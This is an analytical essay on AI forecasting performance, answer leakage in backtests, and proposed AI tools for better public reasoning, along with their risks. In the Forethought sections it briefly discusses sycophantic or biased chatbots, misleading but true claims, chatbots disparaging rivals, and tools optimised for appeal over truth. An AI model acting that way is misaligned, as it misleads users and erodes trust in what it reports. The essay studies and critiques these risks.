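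A Cup has only about fifty questions (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), so luck plays a large part. On the 20 August leaderboard, a bot was first and people were second and third (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

A prize for coming first also weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose many questions depend on an election that could go either way. A forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well half the time and badly the other half, and so has a better chance of winning than one who gives careful probabilities. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

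Comparing teams is more reliable. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals and those of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal:

| Tournament | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
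| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is not statistically significant ($p = 0.935$), but that does not prove the teams are equally good. The spring result, from 99 questions, was compatible with the bots being anywhere from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

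Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

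Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The bots see this price, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Neither had the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to the market price will follow it even when the market overreacts to news. The company also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

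### Tests that give away the answers

Live tournaments take months, so researchers often test models on past questions instead. This is faster, but the answers can leak in several ways.

The choice of questions can give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2025 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another leaked answers this way.

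Search engines also leak answers, even when researchers limit them to pages from before a certain date. Old pages get updated, for instance, or show links to newer stories. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked nearly 400 questions on each of two search engines. At least one page gave away the answer directly for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model forecasting from Google's pages had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free pages, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.10 with pages that leaked heavily.

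The model may also have learned the outcome in training, and even a vague memory of it helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that a leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth. This leaves $1-w$ of the error, so the Brier score, which is the squared error, falls to $(1-w)^2$ of its value without the leak. If a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, it would have scored 0.36 without the leak. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

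Researchers usually look for such memories by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved after their training data ended, and four still did suspiciously better on the earlier of these questions. Models know more about the period around the end of their training data, so they can do better on questions about that period without having seen any answers. Live tournaments avoid the problem because bots forecast events that have not happened yet.

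### People who forecast with an assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights worldwide on 31 December. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often such things usually happen). The control group had a weaker model that would not give forecasts.

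When asked directly, the deliberately poor assistant overestimated the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated it by 20%. Yet people's errors were 28% smaller with the poor assistant than in the control group, and 24% smaller with the good one.

One question produced much of this surprise. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, which is an enormous number. Many people may have confused it with Bitcoin's price, and the poor assistant's inflated figures happened to push them in the right direction. Without that question, the results look different:

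| | Average person's error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Poor assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The poor assistant still helped the average person, perhaps because even a bad estimate prevents wild guesses. But it nearly doubled the error of the group's median. The control group's large mistakes probably went in different directions and mostly cancelled out, whereas the poor assistant pushed everyone's estimates in the same direction.

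This result needs to be replicated, because the researchers removed the Bitcoin question after seeing the data. With all six questions included, the group with the poor assistant had the best median. The study also had no group that worked without AI.

Studies of professionals disagree about whether AI improves forecasts. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers improved. Because the study used only one share, the result depends heavily on how its price happened to move next.

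Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment and found that the ban made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, found that after a financial data service added AI, analysts' reports drew on 26% more sources, but the analysts' relative accuracy fell when they had more information to process. A machine-learning model with the same information showed no such decline, so the limit seems to have been the analysts' capacity to use it.

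### Why shared errors weaken a crowd

The average of many forecasts is usually better than a typical forecast because people's errors partly cancel out. Errors that people share do not cancel. Suppose $n$ forecasters have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ shared terms:

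$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With 100 forecasters and $\sigma$ = 20 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average is 2 points if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.25$, it is about 10 points, roughly the same as for four independent forecasters. Adding more people hardly helps, because the standard deviation cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 10 points here.

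A shared tool can therefore make every forecaster more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose it reduces $\sigma$ from 20 points to 15 but raises $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.25. The standard deviation of the average of 100 forecasts then rises from 4.9 points to 7.6.

AI models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some correlation is unavoidable, though, because an unexpected event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

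People who build bots can use this to choose which models to combine. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026). Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but without it the best combination scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

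A larger crowd of bots does not always forecast better. In the summer tournament, all 274 bots together scored 12.1 points per question below the professionals. This was far worse than the ten best bots, probably because so many of the others were weak.

### Whether AI makes people's errors more alike

There is little direct evidence that using AI makes human forecasters' predictions more correlated. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced, but no more than one would expect if the crowd was just getting closer to the truth.

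This test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also used the first forecasts after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters could have depended on it. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

Financial regulators have warned that AI could lead investors to trade alike, but *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) describes the evidence as scarce. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made people's choices more alike, though people can converge on the truth as well as on a mistake.

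Using the same AI tool can also make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found that a measure of how many errors people had in common fell from 47.1 to 25.7 when they used AI during the task. The AI may have corrected mistakes that most people make, leaving those that fewer people share. The effect therefore depends on whether the tool removes more shared errors than it adds. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning forecasters to use no AI, the same AI or different AIs, then comparing individual and group accuracy.

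### Forecasts that change the event

Scoring works best when the forecast does not affect the outcome. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If officials act on a forecast of a major outbreak and prevent it, the forecast gets a bad score even though it was useful.

Even a perfect record may hide a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a famous forecaster says 5%, and a 95% chance if the forecaster says 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an expected Brier score of 0.0475, so a forecaster judged only on that score has no reason to prefer the 5% forecast, even though it makes the bank much more likely to survive. This matters more if millions of people consult the same few AI systems, because a forecast can start a bank run only if people read it.

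Decision-makers often want to know what would happen under each of their options. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI. They are hard to score, because if a government asks how a tax cut would affect unemployment and then makes the cut, nobody learns what unemployment would have been without it.

### Private forecasts and distant questions

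The owner of a superior AI forecaster can keep its predictions private. An investment fund could trade on them, or a lobbying group could prepare for a law that its opponents don't yet expect. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so any one lead may be short, though its owner could use the gains to stay ahead. Trading would reveal some of the information by moving prices, but lobbying might go unnoticed.

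Dominus's result gives some reason to doubt that current systems have much advantage on questions that already have a market. A forecaster has to beat the price to profit from trading, so matching the best people is not enough if they cannot beat it either. The advantage is probably greater on questions nobody else is forecasting. Hiring superforecasters for such a question takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to Alexander. Outsiders cannot check a private forecasting record, so a company selling forecasts could advertise its successes and leave out its failures.

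Some of the most important questions take decades to resolve, and a model's forecasts on them won't be scored until long after people have stopped using that model. The questions in the Metaculus comparisons resolve within months, so a good record on them is only a proxy for skill at predicting the world in 2050.

Testing models on the past cannot easily fill this gap. A model trained only on text from before 2010 could forecast 2025 without having seen the answers, but it would be a poor stand-in for the model people use now. Training a model on past events in date order does not solve the problem either because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, it mainly teaches short-range forecasting. A more practical check is to ask for milestones. A forecaster who expects a technology to be widespread by 2050 should be able to say how common it will be in 2028, and people can score that answer while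 the longer forecast still matters.

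## Proposals for better reasoning tools and the failures their authors predict

Most politicians, pundits and chief executives have no public record of how often their predictions were right, as forecasters on Metaculus do, so a bold prediction that fails does them little harm. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five AI tools that would make it easier to know whom and what to trust, including one that would give public figures such a record. Forethought has also written about how these kinds of tools could fail, mostly in essays from 2026.

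### The five tools

The most familiar proposal extends Community Notes to the whole web. One AI system would write a note, and another would predict whether a large share of readers would find it helpful. If the prediction was favorable, the note would appear at once, and readers' ratings would later show whether the prediction was right. X's Community Writer also predicts ratings, but X waits for real ones before showing a note. Skipping that wait would save hours, but the public would see some notes before anyone had judged them. Forethought estimates that covering a post would cost one to ten cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

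As people read, a second tool would highlight misleading rhetoric such as loaded language, selective quotation and citations that do not support the claim. This is more expensive. Someone reading 30 pages an hour covers about 600 sentences. If each sentence needs five calls to a model and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for), an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates the cost at a dollar or more, and possibly hundreds of dollars with the best models. The tool would therefore be better suited to checking a government briefing or a newspaper's front page than everything one person reads.

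Provenance tracing would break a document into claims and follow each back through its citations to the original data. It could show, for instance, that five articles rely on the same survey. But models would be checking the output of other models, so errors could build up. The system would also be of little use until it covered a lot of material.

An AI would build a person's track record by collecting their public statements, sorting them into facts, predictions and promises, and checking how each turned out. People could protect their scores by being vague or boring, or by deleting old posts. Forethought suggests averaging a vague claim's score over its plausible meanings and counting deletions. It also expects people with bad scores to attack the tool and perhaps sue.

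The last proposal is a set of public tests of AI honesty. In a "flip test", the tester asks the same question twice but swaps the company or ideology involved, or the opinion the user seems to hold. If the answer changes, the model is biased or sycophantic. In another test, the tester would list and check every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer. That might catch some of the true but misleading statements that chatbots have used to promote conspiracy theories.

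Forethought thinks most of this is already technically possible and that getting people to use it is the harder problem. Few people would seek out such tools, so browsers and social media platforms might have to build them in. A reader of *Strategic awareness tools design sketches*, from the same series, pointed out that most users will be passive and rely on a few who do the checking, and asked who would pay them.

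### Why they might matter for decisions about AI

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from discouraging lies, rather than from people reading notes and scores. If lying reliably makes people look bad, they will lie less, and everyone's information will improve. Forethought compares lying to bribery, which can settle into being rare and punished in one society and normal in another.

People will soon have to decide how to handle AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide the resources of space. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. If these people had well-calibrated beliefs, the author's estimate of the risk would more than halve.

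That number is a personal forecast based on the assumption that ignorance is the main problem. A company that fully understood the danger might still press ahead because it expected a competitor to do so. Better information would help in that case only if it also helped the competitors trust each other.

### Convincing tools that are wrong

The three failures below are forecasts too, about a time when AI systems do much of the work of building these tools. Forethought calls the first one epistemic misalignment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

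1. To make a tool very good, its developers need a way to tell better answers from worse ones.
2. In fields such as philosophy they have no reliable way, so they use a proxy, such as human approval or another AI's judgement.
3. Automated research lets a developer with a lot of computing power optimise for that proxy much harder than human staff could.
4. Users do not know the right answers either, so they cannot see when the tool has drifted from the truth.

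In Forethought's most extreme example, such a tool might mislead people into handing the future over to AI systems that are not conscious, or into mistreating systems that are.

An imperfect proxy does not have to make a tool worse. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is the sum of its soundness and its appeal, which vary between answers with standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_A$ and have correlation $r$. If both are normally distributed, choosing answers that score one point higher changes their soundness on average by

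$$\frac{\sigma_T^2 + r\sigma_T\sigma_A}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2r\sigma_T\sigma_A}.$$

With equal spreads and no correlation, this is half a point, so the tool improves only half as much as its scores do. Soundness falls only if $r < -\sigma_T/\sigma_A$. If appeal varies twice as much as soundness, the correlation has to be below −0.5. So for the prediction to hold, the answers people like best must be markedly less sound than the rest, and a flawed measure alone isn't enough. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in politics, where the instructions that made GPT-4o most persuasive also made it less accurate, but nobody has measured the relationship for philosophy.

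Market pressure is the best reason to doubt the argument. A commenter on Forethought's essay expects businesses to demand systems that are correct rather than pleasant. That seems right where wrong answers lose a business money. But market pressure does little for questions where the buyer never finds out whether the answer was right, and the argument is about such questions.

Forethought wants researchers to work out what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated where there is no ground truth, study how current tools fail, and look for training methods that plausibly lead to the truth. It admits it has no clear picture of a solution. Using AI judges raises the same question, because the judges' own errors could shrink or compound.

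Another commenter argued that the only way to be confident of avoiding this failure is to understand what makes philosophy good, and that readers might otherwise think AI companies could easily handle the problem. One of the essay's authors replied that they were aiming for measures that would help somewhat and leave the rest partly to luck. The author thought that slower AI development would probably reduce the risk, but that even a very long pause would not make it very low.

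### Trust that outlasts its reasons

People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. This is usually harmless. Forethought's worry about trust lock-in depends on two further premises: the tool that wins early trust may not deserve it, and it then shapes what people think of the alternatives. Unlike a printed encyclopedia, a chatbot can recommend itself and disparage its rivals when people ask about them.

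A misinformation checker is the clearest case, since its verdicts influence who else seems credible. Someone with an agenda could build one that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would become established first and remain in use because its owner profits from it.

However, users leave popular products when something visibly better comes along, so lock-in is a danger mainly where people cannot see which tool is better. An AI forecaster that repeatedly did worse than its rivals on public questions would struggle to keep its reputation, which is why Forethought is less worried about forecasting than about fact-checking.

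Its remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so that anyone who doubts a tool can examine how it reached its answers. Organisations with good incentives but little money could test the tools of richer ones. People would then have to trust the testers, so the problem of trust would remain. As a partial answer, the 2024 essay proposes that several institutions with different political loyalties each check the same systems, so that most people trust at least one of the institutions.

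Forethought argues against holding tools back until developers are sure they deserve trust. It says "some tool is still going to get the first-mover advantage", so if the people who worry about lock-in wait, they may leave the lead to those who don't. This argument is persuasive for fact-checking on X, where Grok already has the lead, but weaker where no rival is close to release. It also fits badly with Forethought's view that a mediocre early tool is the most likely cause of lock-in, since careful developers can build a mediocre tool too. They could reduce that risk by releasing early but making their tool easy to replace, for example by publishing its data and letting users take their records elsewhere.

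### Information as a source of power

Automated research would also strengthen the loop that keeps the owner of the best tools ahead. The owner would spend money gained from better information on computing power, and use it to build still better tools. The gains could also be political. For example, a governing party with much better forecasts than the opposition might know which concessions its opponents would accept before they knew themselves. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) also lists the concentration of power among its seven threats, and mentions authority passing to the companies that provide the models.

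Whether such a lead grows depends on how fast others catch up. Suppose the owner's gains would widen the lead by 20% a year if nobody else improved, and rivals close a share $c$ of the gap each year. The lead is then multiplied by $1.2(1-c)$ each year, so it grows only if $c$ is below about 17%. Alexander estimates that specialised forecasting systems have a six-month lead, which suggests that rivals currently close the gap much faster than 17% a year. An owner who kept the best tools secret could slow rivals down.

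The 2024 essay suggests giving AI companies, governments and opposition parties access to powerful tools at similar times, so that each can check the others. But better reasoning tools would also speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to a commenter on Forethought's later essay, because good research depends largely on good judgement about evidence. The size of this effect is unclear, and the commenter doubts that every gain in judgement brings an equal gain in capability.

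Forethought describes a possible future in which companies and states flood the public with distractions and may end up misinformed themselves, because their own AI systems learn from the same polluted text. Forethought is unsure whether this is more likely than a future in which they keep good information for themselves.

### Whether good and bad conditions feed themselves

All of this rests on the claim that a society's ability to find the truth reinforces itself. People who reason well can recognise tools and sources that would help them reason better, while badly informed people have trouble doing so. Forethought points to the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of improvement, and to cults as examples of decline. Scientology, for instance, treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds more feedback loops, because models learn from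 text that earlier models wrote, and early products shape what users expect.

These examples show that such loops exist, but they are weak evidence of how often the loops prevail, because Forethought chose cases in which they progressed far.

Forethought concedes several correcting forces:

- Deceiving people takes willing helpers, and the more someone distorts the truth, the more opposition they provoke.
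- When information is good, people have little incentive to keep guarding it.
- Liars adapt to better checking, and people who lose trust in their sources find new ways to check.
- Some questions are too uncertain for any tool to settle, which limits how good things can get.
- People are not infinitely suggestible and can often hear what other countries or communities say, which limits how bad things can get.

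Forethought expects AI to weaken most of these, because automated propaganda needs few willing helpers and AI changes much faster than institutions adapt. It therefore considers it "decently likely" that people's grasp of the truth will become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

But AI also makes correction easier and faster. AI writers have increased the number of Community Notes on X, and Grok's answers have moved closer to those of other chatbots even though its owner wanted something different. A runaway decline requires deception to speed up more than checking does. Forethought partly accepts this in a footnote, where it suggests that tracing tools may favour the honest side because provenance is hard to fake.

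### Fast progress where feedback is cheap

Forethought's essay met a more basic objection on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The objection was that AI advances fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics and coding, and has so far helped little with philosophy or long-term strategy. If that is right, AI will speed up the changes that people need to understand without helping them much to understand those changes.

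Wei Dai, who has long written about this problem, thinks AI could slow progress in philosophy. It is much easier to measure whether an argument persuaded somebody than whether it was sound, so models may improve faster at defending bad ideas than at finding good ones.

The objection's prediction came true in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

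Forecasting fits less well, because the best bots have caught up with the professionals on Metaculus even though feedback takes weeks or months. Being able to score the answers eventually seems to matter more than scoring them quickly. Forecasting is also part of strategy, so "helps little" is now too strong for plans that run over a few months, though it may still be true of plans that run over decades.

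Nobody has a comparable measure for philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay that takes up Dai's worry, asks whether the training behind the gains in mathematics is making models worse at open-ended thought. This training rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. It usually gives no reward for saying "I don't know" or for pointing out that a question is confused, which philosophy often requires. Some evidence suggests that it also makes models try fewer approaches. When allowed many attempts at each problem, some models solved more problems before the training than after it. Other researchers dispute this and report that longer, better-designed training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

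The essay proposes a test that compares a model's philosophical ability at different stages of training, since its author knows of no existing one. Companies would keep copies of a model from before and after each stage, and philosophers would grade the copies' reasoning. The test would include trick questions, such as one that falsely assumes Gödel proved arithmetic inconsistent and asks why.

Developers can also train models in fields without automatic checks. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which an AI judge scores answers against a written list of criteria. This weakens the objection if the criteria capture good reasoning. Otherwise, the model will learn to give answers that score well even when the reasoning is poor, which is how Forethought expects epistemic misalignment to begin.

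Another hope is that philosophical skill will come with technical skill, as it did in England, which produced both analytical philosophy and the Industrial Revolution. A commenter raised this idea with Forethought but doubted it, because technology may no longer need much help from philosophy and AI's abilities are more uneven than people's.

### The account by Yang and colleagues

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) express a similar level of concern in *AI Epistemic Risks*, but their argument is different. The paper came out in June, and its 30 authors include Hackenburg as well as Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who built DebunkBot. Forethought mostly asks what happens once AI builds the tools. Yang and colleagues start from what AI already does to its users, so their argument does not depend on automated research. They name three mechanisms and expect each to make the others worse.

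| | Experiments have found | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Chatbots can change people's opinions, in both true and false directions | Lasting damage to what a whole society believes |
| Handing thinking over to AI | People can do worse, and give up sooner, just after losing access to it | A broad decline in the ability to reason |
| Feedback loops between people and AI | AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike | Ideas that keep narrowing, or a public split into separate groups |

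Yang and colleagues say that the loops are already making ideas more uniform. They also believe that AI could improve people's understanding more than any earlier technology, but that this "will not happen by default".

### Are ideas getting narrower?

The best evidence that using AI makes people's ideas more alike is a review by de Rooij and Biskjaer, described in *Doom Researching* (2026), which pooled 61 effects from 19 studies. The effect was small, but larger when the task restricted what people could suggest. People may not notice this similarity in their own work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse.

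The models themselves are a likely cause. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten of them and found that leading models often gave a narrow range of answers even when many others were valid. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, did not solve this.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that a model also becomes less varied when it stops giving toxic or false answers, so less variety is not always a loss. The harm comes from losing good alternatives, and studies that measure only how similar texts are cannot show whether the lost answers were good or bad.

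Companies also have a reason to keep their models varied, because a model that always explores the same ideas is a poor research assistant. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, but they expect the incentive to be weak in government communications, law and everyday conversation, where users tend to prefer a safe answer.

The narrowing described so far happens in one step, from a model to its users. *Doom Researching* attributes to Peterson a more alarming forecast, which it calls "knowledge collapse", in which the narrowing repeats. Models favour common ideas, people pick these up and publish them, and the next models learn from what was published.

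A simple calculation gives an idea of when that would happen. Let $V$ be the variety of text written by people, and suppose a model's output keeps a fraction $k$ of the variety in its training text. If a share $s$ of that text comes from the previous model, whose output had variety $v_t$, then roughly

$$v_{t+1} = k\left[(1-s)V + s\,v_t\right],$$

which settles at $v = k(1-s)V/(1-ks)$. With $k = 0.9$, the long-run results are:

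| AI's share of the training text | Variety that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 9% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% |

Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. At that share, a model loses almost no more over repeated steps than it loses in one. A collapse would happen only if AI text replaced nearly all other text, or if people started writing like the models, so that $V$ fell too. Developers can also filter their training data. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether people keep producing independent work. The small effect in de Rooij and Biskjaer's review gives some reason to doubt that they will.

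AI could also drive people apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers its user may learn to confirm that user's views. They cite an experiment with 900 people in which giving GPT-4 personal details raised the odds of agreement by over 80%, but tailoring made little difference in much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A model could also give all new users the same bland answer while giving agreeable answers to users whose history it has. Companies could check for this by asking the same questions through accounts with different histories and measuring how much the answers differ.
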